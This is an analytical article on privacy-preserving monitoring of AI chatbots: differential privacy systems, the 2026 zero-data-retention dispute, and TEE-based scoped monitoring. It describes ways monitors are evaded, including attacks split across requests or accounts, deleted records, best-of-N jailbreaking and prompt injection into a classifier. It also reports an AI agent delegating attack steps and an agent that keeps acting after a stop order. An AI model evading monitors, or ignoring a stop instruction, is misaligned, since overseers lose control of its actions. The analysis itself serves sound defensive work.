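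The model's preference for Urania's summaries is weak evidence that they are better. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The non-private system filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When the model scored summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more sensitive to the loss of detail than the model was.

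Their evidence that Urania leaks less in practice is also weak. They tried to detect from the summaries whether a sensitive conversation was in the data, and got an AUC of 0.58 for the simplified Clio and 0.53 for Urania, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. With 200 runs per system, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

The attack by Annamalai and colleagues is a harder test. Against a version of Urania with ε set to 25, the cautious attacker's precision fell from 100% to 48% with Claude models. With ε at 50 it was 65%, and with Qwen models it was still 100%. These are extremely weak settings. At ε = 25 the guarantee allows a factor of about 72 billion, so the improvement shows that noise can confuse this attack, but not that the formal limit provided the protection.

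Google researchers have since tried to preserve more detail. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops the clustering step. It adds noise to keyword counts, removes rare keywords and has a language model propose categories from the rest. If the noise leaves no keywords, the model proposes categories from its general knowledge, so the result becomes vague instead of random. In their tests, Urania deteriorated quickly at small values of ε, while CALLIOPE's descriptions made it easier to tell which cluster a text came from. Running CALLIOPE on over a million short texts costs about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

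In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) instead published an artificial table with statistical patterns similar to those in the real conversations. Analysts can use it for questions that cluster descriptions rarely answer, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms.

### Google's study of image prompts

Google has also used Urania on its own users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The researchers sorted these into about 800 clusters and measured 21 features, such as whether the user asked for different lighting. They didn't look at any user's images or read individual prompts.

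There were many uses beyond social media, including product photos, floor plans and chemistry diagrams. Nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral images involved people, and meme formats and absurd humour were rare.

The study reports a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ at 0. One conversation could thus change the probability of any result by about 4%. This is a far stronger guarantee than any setting in the 2025 tests, and random sampling probably explains part of the difference. If each conversation has a chance *q* of entering the sample, and the analysis of the sample costs ε, then including a particular conversation can raise the probability of a result by a factor of at most

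(1 − *q*) + *q*e^ε = 1 + *q*(e^ε − 1)

With *q* at 1% and ε at 1.6, the factor is 1.04, equivalent to a total ε of about 0.04. The protection depends on nobody knowing which conversations were sampled. Tucker-Ray and colleagues confirm that they sampled at random, but their section on privacy accounting omits the sampling rate and the privacy loss from each step.

As in Anthropic's outside studies, no one could check the model's classifications against the conversations. The analysis also used only text, so it would reveal almost nothing about a conversation in which a user uploaded two pictures and wrote "make this look like this". Tucker-Ray and colleagues therefore treat their results as indications of direction and rank, not precise measurements.

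### What the guarantee leaves out

Urania's guarantee covers only the published output. The provider still holds the original conversations, and models still read them. An employee, a hacker or a court with access to the conversations could read everything in them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, as do Cohen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier Google design that narrows it by having a model summarise the conversations inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to keep its operator from reading the contents.

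The guarantee also protects single conversations, not people. Someone with several conversations in the data gets less protection, because removing them all takes several steps and each step can change the probabilities by a factor of e^ε. For *m* conversations and δ = 0, the limit is

e^(*m*ε)

At ε = 1, a person with five conversations is protected only at ε = 5. At Google's reported ε of 0.04, someone with 100 conversations in the data is protected only at ε = 4, which allows a factor of about 55. The same applies to a company whose secret project comes up in 100 employees' conversations. Designers can instead define *D* and *D′* to differ by a whole user, but then they need more noise or a limit on how many conversations each user contributes.

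Repeated studies of the same conversations also weaken the privacy guarantee. Twenty-five studies with an ε of 0.04 each would have a combined ε of 1. A provider that reports only each study's ε can make the protection look stronger than it is.

Finally, DP doesn't prevent readers from drawing conclusions about one person from patterns that hold for many people. If the published results show that most users who ask about a certain drug have a certain disease, a reader may conclude that Keller's baker has it, whether or not her letter was in the data.

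### Why the same guarantee can't catch individuals

DP makes the output almost independent of any one conversation. A system that has to detect a single dangerous conversation needs the opposite. Suppose a differentially private monitor is supposed to raise an alarm when someone plans an attack. Let *D* include the plotter's conversation, let *D′* be the same data without it, and let *E* be all the outputs that contain an alarm. The definition then gives

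detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ

Here the false alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when the plotter's conversation isn't in the data. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 15% |

A better classifier can't exceed these limits, because they follow from the definition of DP. To detect 90% of such conversations, the system would need an ε of at least 6.8. The guarantee for harmless users would then allow their data to change the probability of an output by up to a factor of 900.

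The figures depend on what counts as one change. Suppose a harmless conversation from the same account replaces the plotter's. If the system defines privacy by adding or removing records, this counts as two changes, so 2ε replaces ε. The limit is then 0.74% at ε = 1, and there is practically no limit at ε = 5. If the system defines privacy by replacing one record with another, this counts as one change, and the figures in the table still apply.

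Campaigns are easier to detect. At ε = 1, seven conversations from the same spam operation have a combined factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, which is too large to limit detection in any useful way. The arithmetic that weakens protection for heavy users therefore also allows a private system to report large-scale misuse.

A provider can publish differentially private statistics and still run ordinary classifiers to look for individual threats. But the guarantee doesn't cover the classifiers' flags or anything staff read because of them, so the provider can't truthfully describe its whole monitoring system as differentially private.

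### Privacy only for people who are not targets

*Private Algorithms for the Protected in Social Network Search* (Kearns, Roth, Wu and Yaroslavtsev, 2016) proposed a way around this limit. It divides people into a protected group and legitimate targets, such as terrorists or, in a public health search, carriers of an infectious disease. The DP rule then has to hold only when *D* and *D′* differ in a protected person's data. A target's data can change the output by any amount, so the limit on detection no longer applies to targets.

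This algorithm is designed for searches through social networks, in which investigators examine people connected to known targets. It adds noise when choosing whom to examine next, so its results reveal little about any protected person's connections.

This approach needs a reliable way to identify targets. A medical test can usually establish whether someone carries a disease, but a chatbot conversation rarely shows whether its author is dangerous. Suppose a thriller writer and a real plotter send the same message. The writer belongs to the protected group, so at ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor can flag the writer's message at most 0.27% of the time. If the monitor has only the text, it must flag the plotter's message at the same rate. The old limit therefore still applies to any message that a protected person might also write.

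The provider could escape the limit by treating everyone it flags as a target. The guarantee would then hold by definition, but it would not protect anyone flagged by mistake. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, about 100,000 harmless ones would lose their protection, and staff would be most likely to read those.

More evidence, such as an account's history, might distinguish the writer from the plotter, but the provider would have to examine both people more closely to get it, before knowing which of them was protected. The proposal works best when a check can settle the question without much further reading, such as when an image exactly matches a known picture of child abuse.

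Someone also has to decide which people count as targets. The mathematics would work the same way if a government put journalists or opposition politicians in that group. Users would therefore need legal limits on who can be a target and an independent check that the provider follows those limits.

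## The 2026 dispute over storing business customers' data

A monitor needs some record of earlier requests to catch an attacker whose requests look harmless individually. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about who should keep that record when the customer is a business with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. By the end of November, both companies were offering or testing much the same arrangement, in which the customer holds the text and automated systems scan it for the provider.

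### From the 30-day rule to customer-held records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to keep the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to "Mythos-class" models. The first were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, though Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. ZDR continued for Anthropic's other models. Customers had to switch retention on to use Fable, but they could do so for one workspace and keep ZDR in the rest.

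By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use.

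On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, an automated system meant to detect patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the text. The next day, Anthropic employee Sholto Douglas wrote on X that his company had been developing a similar system with more than 100 customers. The Stack quotes him as saying the two companies had arrived at "the same solution".

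Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR. The 30-day rule still applied to ZDR customers who had not been told they were eligible.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month, but neither this report nor 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese report based on OpenAI's product page, mentions one, though both date from late November. On 23 November, Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta. Two days later, OpenAI announced that a few customers were testing Private Inference,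 which is supposed to hide their text from OpenAI even while its models process it.

### Why the monitor needs a memory

A monitor that works within an ordinary ZDR agreement scores each request separately. Axios reports an example of what such a monitor can miss, from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question on its own could come from an employee who defends the company's network.

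Suppose that, among people who ask such questions, there is 1 attacker for every 10,000 others. Suppose also that each of four questions is five times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one question, the odds that the user is an attacker are only 1 to 2,000. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the odds to

5⁴ / 10,000 = 625 / 10,000 = 1 to 16

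That is a probability of about 6%, which might justify a closer look. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a professional hired to test the company's defences might well ask all four questions.

In this simple case, the provider could delete the text and keep only one number per account, which the monitor would multiply by five after each suspicious question. Storing that number might even be compatible with ZDR, since Anthropic already keeps its safety classifiers' results for ZDR customers.

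A running score can't capture evidence that depends on how requests are connected. Four questions about the same company's servers are more worrying than four about different companies, but the monitor can detect this only if the stored record includes the company's name. Developers also can't list in advance every detail that may matter later. Keeping the full text avoids having to choose which details to store, but it reduces privacy the most.

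One of Anthropic's own examples requires less storage. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

But if the classifiers flagged most of the failed attempts, a count of flags per account would reveal the attack without storing any text. Anthropic's other examples, espionage and data extortion, are better reasons for storage because every step may go unflagged. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

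A monitor may also need earlier requests when the user has done nothing wrong. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after the user tells it to stop. To detect this, the monitor has to compare the agent's latest action with an instruction that may have come much earlier.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the companies disagreed about how much original text an investigation needs beyond the monitor's signals and who should hold that text.

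### The arguments over mandatory storage

Anthropic called 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in its August 2026 risk report, as quoted by Axios. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. In September, Anthropic added that some attackers had used credentials stolen from its business customers. A single request from a thief can look like an employee's, so the monitor may have to compare it with the account's normal traffic.

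Anthropic's willingness to lose customers is some evidence that it believed this argument. But for nearly 12 weeks, from 1 September until the EFS beta opened, it let eligible customers use Fable without the storage it had called essential. It may have considered these customers low-risk and relied on Fable's other safeguards. If so, that supports storing text from only some businesses, a narrower policy than the one Anthropic introduced in June.

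OpenAI agreed that checks on single requests miss some serious misuse. But it objected to requiring customers to let a provider keep sensitive text, which can conflict with their security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. It claimed that automated systems could find this misuse without giving its staff access to the text. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal also saw a commercial motive, interpreting the preview as an attempt to win over dissatisfied Anthropic customers.

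Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for monitoring across requests, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the stored text helps to catch or how often the monitor flags legitimate work.

Regulated businesses had more specific objections. Anthropic reports that many of them must follow rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own reviewers are trained and cleared to review this material, but Anthropic's might not be, however carefully Anthropic logs access. Having another company store sensitive data also means notifying customers, changing contracts and auditing the new storage. The Next Web notes that storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

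Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on these problems. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the center's president, Scott DePasquale, says the banks mainly wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could access, and when a person could look.

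### Who holds the text, the keys and the alerts

The 30-day rule is the best documented of the three designs because Anthropic published detailed terms and a technical paper on it. The details of EFS come from its September announcement and from reports on the beta, including Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) and Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The table's column on Private Safety Processing relies on OpenAI's August preview, so it describes what OpenAI promised.

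| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Prompts and outputs, for 30 days | Prompts and outputs, for an unspecified period | Prompts, outputs and sometimes the model's reasoning, for 30 days |
| Location | Anthropic's systems, or Amazon's or Google's for customers of their clouds | The customer's systems, with storage at OpenAI as a planned option | The customer's own cloud account |
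| Encryption keys | The provider's, or the customer's as an option for some | The customer's, if OpenAI stores the text | The customer's |
| Who or what reads the text | Classifiers, and approved staff in some cases | Automated systems | Automated systems, run by the cloud company in some versions |
| What the provider learns from a flag | Reviewers can read the conversation | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata |
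| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
| Status in late November 2026 | In force since June, with exemptions since September | Rollout began in September | Public beta for eligible customers |

A customer that holds the encryption key can control its use, but the monitor still needs the key to read the text. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes a similar arrangement for data that Anthropic stores. The customer keeps the key in its own cloud account, Anthropic uses it, and the cloud provider's audit log records each operation. The log can show when Anthropic used the key, but not what Anthropic's software did with the text.

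EFS also doesn't replace the checks that run while the user waits. According to Metz, Anthropic's software scans the stored records in occasional 15-minute sessions, so an alert may arrive after an attack has succeeded. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the monitoring and the text stays within its systems. These customers have to trust the cloud company as well as Anthropic's software.

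"Zero data retention" is a misleading name here, because it means only that the provider keeps no copy. A business that previously kept no record of its exchanges with Claude now has to store 30 days of them. An intruder in its cloud account could try to steal them, and a court might order the business to hand them over.

When EFS detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or replies. According to Abdullahi, the report lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, and the customer's security team then reviews those transcripts. But Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both accounts could be correct if the IDs let staff find the same exchanges in the customer's own application logs. A customer without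 such logs might have trouble investigating the alert.

### Exceptions, and users who never had zero retention

OpenAI promises that its staff won't see flagged content, but a footnote keeps the usual ZDR exception for images of possible child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report. Customers can also choose to send OpenAI other content, for example to appeal a decision.

Anthropic's general terms for ZDR contain a broader exception that allows it to store inputs and outputs when needed to comply with the law or to "combat misuse or harm". The second ground leaves much more to the company's judgement than a duty to report one kind of image. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic can also keep flagged text for longer than 30 days, up to its usual limit of two years.

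Other gaps depend on the product. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers only requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for sending prompts to Claude. It does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Claude Managed Agents. A law firm's questions about a contract could therefore be in the firm's own storage while the uploaded contract is in Anthropic's.

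The dispute did not involve consumer accounts. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for users of Claude Free, Pro and Max, because the company already kept their conversations. OpenAI's ZDR has never covered the Free, Go, Plus or Pro versions of ChatGPT. A hospital may therefore get protections for a medical report that someone pasting the same report into a personal account would not.

### When the customer is the suspect

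Customer-held records work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses credentials stolen from a bank, the bank has a strong reason to investigate, and it can compare the suspicious requests with its own login records, which Anthropic may not have. A company can also investigate a dishonest employee or an agent that has broken into an internal database, as long as the suspect doesn't control the storage or receive the alerts.

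The arrangement is much weaker when the company is the suspect. Criminals could set up a small security consultancy, get approval for EFS and split an attack into 40 requests. If the monitor detected the pattern, it would alert the consultancy, and the criminals would know to change their methods. They could then delete the records, destroy the encryption key or report back that the requests were part of an authorised security test.

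The provider gets an alert too and can close the account. But without the text, it can't check the criminals' explanation or find out which companies they were attacking, so it can't warn the victims. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have read the conversations.

The protected storage format might make it harder for a customer to alter a record without leaving traces, but it wouldn't prevent deletion. A provider could partly solve this by keeping a hash of each record, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text does. The provider could then check whether records the customer later hands over are complete and unaltered. Hashes wouldn't force a guilty customer to hand anything over, so the provider would also have to stop serving customers whose records disappear.

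Monitoring under EFS may also miss attacks spread over several customers. Anthropic cites misuse involving many accounts as one reason for storage, but EFS keeps each company's text in its own cloud. If half of a plan goes through one company's account and half through another's, a monitor that scans each store separately may find nothing suspicious in either. The provider can link the two halves if each triggers an alert, but not otherwise.

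OpenAI can use a signal from Private Safety Processing to decide on enforcement without seeing the text behind it, which can also cause difficulties for innocent customers. If the monitor mistakes a vaccine laboratory's work for weapons research and OpenAI suspends the laboratory's access, the laboratory can choose whether to share the flagged text, but it may have to do so to get its access back. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of such systems in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

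Gogia thinks ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer. That is reasonable for a large bank with its own security staff and a regulator that can inspect it, but riskier for a new company that the provider knows little about. A provider could therefore let well-known customers hold their own records and keep other customers' text for a limited time. Anthropic's interim policy came close to this, since ZDR customers without a notice of eligibility still had to accept the 30-day rule to use Fable.

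## Monitoring whose limits the monitored party can verify

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business keeps its own records, but it has to trust Anthropic about what the scanning software looks for. *Auditor-in-a-Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing* points out that the same system works whether its instructions concern biological weapons or political affiliation. A contract can forbid the provider from widening the search to trade secrets or criticism of the government, but it gives the customer no way to check whether the provider has complied.

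*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a technical check. That post's author wrote the short paper with Ben Penchas and a third researcher for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The check relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated parts of a computer that are supposed to keep out even the machine's operator.

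### How a computer proves which program it runs

Early TEEs protected a single application in a small area of memory. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run in them without a rewrite, and the large cloud companies rent them out. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what is running inside. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, and Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the procedure, which in outline has six steps:

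1. The processor encrypts the program's data before they leave for the memory chips and keeps the key where no software can read it. The operating system handles only encrypted data.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads and combines it with the previous result: new measurement = Hash(old measurement, next piece). If anyone changes a single line in any piece, the final measurement changes.
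3. The outside party sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware returns Sign(measurement, nonce), a signature that only its secret key can produce. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine TEE.
5. The outside party checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
6. If everything matches, it sends its data, encrypted so that only the program inside the TEE can decrypt them.

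Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could reuse a signature from last week, when the machine was still running the right program. The outside party can compile the published source code to get the expected measurement. This works only if compiling the code always produces an identical program, which requires the same version of every tool and library. Many developers instead rely on a build service that signs a statement of which source code it used.

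Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode with its own attestation, and the main processor and the GPU can encrypt the traffic between them.

The procedure is good at catching simple tampering. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* to let people confirm that the developer of an AI agent runs the safety check it advertises. They changed a line of the safety program in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

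### A plan that both sides sign

In verifiably-scoped monitoring, the provider and the customer first write and sign a plan. It specifies the input data, the code and open-weight model that will run, the model's instructions, and the permitted outputs.

The program in the TEE then creates a pair of keys and publishes the one for encrypting. The provider uses it to encrypt each exchange and stores only the encrypted copy, which it can't read. To run a check, the provider sends the signed plan, the encrypted records and its question into the TEE. The program compares the question with the plan and rejects it if it's out of scope. Otherwise the model examines the decrypted text, and the program releases only the kind of answer that the plan allows. The provider can't add a category without a new signature from the customer.

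Unlike ordinary ZDR, this gives the monitor a memory of earlier requests. The post calls the arrangement "ZDR-lite" and acknowledges that the records still exist and could leak.

Ordinary code, rather than a language model, can enforce the form of the answer. If the plan allows only yes or no, at most one bit leaves the TEE per run, even if someone plants instructions in a conversation and takes control of the classifier. The attack on Clio worked because Clio's output was free text, which could include a patient's disease. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies a similar limit to a model that inspects confidential files. The model may answer only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits.

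The researchers have published working code that runs on a protected virtual machine from the company Tinfoil. The example plan uses the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. A log records signatures, rejected questions and appeals without the text behind them. In the demonstration, a user uploads her chat messages, and a fictional AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. The program withholds the counts for very small groups and releases the rest.

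The system is still a prototype. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, and no hostile party has seriously tried to break the system. A reader of *Auditor-in-a-Box* objected that people who submit their own data can easily tamper with it. The objection applies to the demonstration, where the user could leave out an incriminating message, but much less to ZDR-lite, where the provider makes the records.

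The post gives no detection rate or false positive rate. Jin and colleagues measured a smaller open-weight classifier, Llama Guard 3, on a public collection of chatbot conversations. It detected 54% of the unsafe items, and 59% of its flags were correct. A larger model with narrower instructions may well do better, but a signature does not improve its accuracy.

### A hospital and a provider

Suppose a hospital's staff have 6,000 exchanges a day with a chatbot. The hospital and the provider sign a plan that allows one question a day about these exchanges, whether anyone asked for help making a chemical or biological weapon, and only a yes or no answer. The hospital's IT department compiles the published program, requests an attestation and compares the measurements to check that the same program is running. Months later, the provider asks which employees are discussing a union. The program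 rejects the question and logs the rejection.

So far the plan protects the staff well, but the provider may not learn much from it. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, the chance of a day without a false flag is

0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%

The answer would be yes almost every day, whether or not anyone was planning an attack. Even with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a false yes would occur on about 6% of days. The plan could instead require five flags on one account within a week. That would remove most accidental alarms, though probably not those caused by a toxicologist who regularly asks about poisons.

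When the answer is yes, the hospital can appeal inside the TEE. It can correct an error in the data that triggered the classifier, or propose a second question whose answer would clear it. The post argues that a wrongly flagged party always has evidence of its innocence, and that the provider can therefore use a more sensitive classifier. This seems too optimistic, because a nurse who asked about a lethal dose out of curiosity may have no evidence of that, and a hospital with a false alarm every day would spend a lot of time on appeals. A dishonest customer could also use appeals to learn what gets past the classifier, so the post proposes a public record of failed attempts.

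The limit on output also doesn't stop a provider from learning sensitive facts about individual patients. Thirty yes-or-no answers a month carry at most 30 bits, far too few to copy out a conversation, but 18 bits are enough to single out one of 200,000 patients, and one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular patient has HIV. Only the check on the question prevents this. In the researchers' example plan, a language model makes that check, and a provider might find a wording that the model accepts. The hospital could avoid this risk by fixing the exact question in the plan, but it would then have to renegotiate whenever the provider wanted to change a word.

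### What the protection costs

Computing inside a TEE needn't be slow. Duddu and He cite benchmarks with an overhead of less than 7%. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports just under 1% extra delay on long inputs for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is about the size of the model in the monitoring example.

Less favourable set-ups are much slower or more expensive. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* found that standard AI software, used in a straightforward way, ran 1.87 times slower on a protected GPU because of the encryption between processor and GPU. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), tests in Amazon's TEEs cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary computing on a main processor and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. Most of the 21.7-fold difference comes from not using a GPU, since ordinary computing on a main processor was already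 about ten times as expensive as on a GPU.

Jin and colleagues' agent responded 25% to 38% more slowly in an Amazon TEE, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one. But the agent called all its language models through outside services, so the text left the TEE. A monitor that has to hide the text from the provider would need to run its classifier inside the TEE, and these figures don't include the time or money that would take.

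Signing adds up too. Each attestation took Jin and colleagues about a tenth of a second, so signing a million results one after another would take nearly 28 hours. Duddu and He sign them in batches. For four customers, the program hashes each result to get A, B, C and D, and then computes

top value = Hash(Hash(A, B), Hash(C, D))

The hardware signs only the top value. The third customer can recompute that value by combining its own result with D and Hash(A, B), without seeing anyone else's text. With a million results in the batch, each customer needs about 20 such hashes.

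The classifier itself is probably the larger expense. Anthropic and Google made their monitoring cheap by using probes that read the activations of their own models, and a TEE that runs only a separate open-weight classifier doesn't have access to those activations.

### The copy outside the TEE

The hospital's check has a serious gap, because it cannot rule out a second monitor. In ZDR-lite, the provider encrypts the records itself, so it has the readable text first. It could run another, unsigned monitor on that text, and the attestation would still succeed. The customer can therefore verify the scope of only the attested monitor, although the paper's abstract says the customer can verify the scope of the provider's monitoring. The post addresses this problem in its discussion of audits, where it distinguishes proof that an agreed check runs from proof that nothing else runs. For the second,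 it relies on human auditors who have wide access to the company and come back regularly.

A provider could close the gap by also running the chatbot's own model in a TEE. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and comparable services from Google and Meta are built to keep the operator from reading prompts, and OpenAI's Private Inference has the same aim. In the common pattern Gloria Z describes, the app on the user's phone checks the attestation and then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the company's other servers pass on text they can't read. A public log of software releases makes it harder for the company to run a special version for one user. Relays can hide who sent a request, so that an operator can't direct one person's messages to a compromised machine.

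Gloria Z's comparison covers these privacy measures but not which checks for misuse Apple, Google or Meta run. The design leaves room for such checks. She suggests running every prompt through safety classifiers inside the protected system and passing flagged text to another private system to decide what to do. If the plan that users can inspect covered both the chatbot and its monitor, users would encrypt their text only for machines running that exact combination, and a second monitor outside the protected system couldn't read it.

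No employee could then correct a false alarm by reading the conversation, unless the user chose to share it or the plan let the program release an excerpt. The provider would also have to let outsiders inspect much of its model-serving software, which companies usually keep secret. The most capable models don't fit in a single TEE, so the protection has to extend across many chips.

Small omissions from the measurement can defeat the whole scheme. Before Meta launched the WhatsApp feature that summarises people's encrypted messages, the security company Trail of Bits examined it and found several flaws that broke its privacy protection. Meta has since fixed them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input missing from the measurement can become a weakness. For example, a program might read a "debug" setting at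 startup that makes it copy every message to a file outside the TEE. If the measurement covers the program but not the setting, the attestation is the same whether copying is on or off.

### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys in their chips. Anyone who obtained one of these keys, or could certify a new one, could sign a false measurement without running the program. Customers can't inspect how the companies make the chips or guard the keys. Gloria Z considers this the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in agreements between governments, since a state might pressure a chip maker in its territory.

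Flaws in the chips are a more ordinary danger. The Spectre and Foreshadow attacks exploited the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, which let other software on the same machine read protected memory. Plundervolt changed the processor's voltage to cause calculation errors that leaked keys. Manufacturers can patch many such flaws, so a customer has to check the version of the chip's internal software as well as the measurement of the program. Someone with physical access can attack the connection between the processor and its memory. The provider in the hospital example would have that access if it owned the machines, so there is good reason to run the monitor at a separate cloud company.

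Encryption also doesn't stop the operator from seeing when a request arrives and how long the answer takes. If a monitor worked longer on suspicious text, the delay would reveal its verdict. Duddu and He make the model produce the same number of tokens every time. Rowstron suggests a constant response time, such as 20 minutes, which might suit a daily check but would be too slow for a chatbot.

### Computing on encrypted text

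Homomorphic encryption would remove the chip maker from the arrangement. It lets one party compute on data that stay encrypted throughout, and only the owner of the key can read the result. A toy version of the RSA cipher illustrates the idea. It encrypts a number by raising it to the third power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. A stranger who knows only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, whose remainder is 17. The owner decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and again taking the remainder, which gives 8, the product of the original 2 and 4.

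The toy can only multiply, and its numbers are far too small to be secure. A language model needs billions of additions and multiplications as well as other operations, and the methods that support all of these are slow. Duddu and He report that cryptographic methods for running generative models, including homomorphic encryption, take hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a 300-token reply would take almost 17 hours. A classifier that produces only a one-token verdict would be faster, but checking the hospital's 6,000 daily exchanges would still take about two weeks of computing.

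Homomorphic encryption also lets a guilty customer hide the result. If the hospital encrypts the text, only the hospital can decrypt the flag. A related method, functional encryption, fits the problem better because it gives the provider a key that reveals the result of one agreed calculation and nothing else about the text. In principle, this allows scoped monitoring without trusted hardware, but Duddu and He say that the standard versions of these methods handle structured data such as numbers and keywords, and don't readily support questions about meaning.

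This is why researchers have turned to models in TEEs. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google, argues that a capable model can act as the trusted third party in problems that cryptography can't yet handle, provided it keeps no memory and strict rules limit its inputs and outputs.

### Broad categories and public classifiers

Even with perfect hardware, attestation proves only which program ran. In the hospital example, a plan to flag "content harmful to public order" would pass every check, and so would a plan with a sensible category but a classifier that constantly misjudges it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a safety check ran as proof of safety. How narrow a plan is depends on who negotiates it. A hospital can hire a lawyer and threaten to leave, but someone with a personal account would probably have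 to accept a standard plan. An outside body, such as a regulator or a privacy group, could at least check that plan and request attestations on users' behalf without seeing their text.

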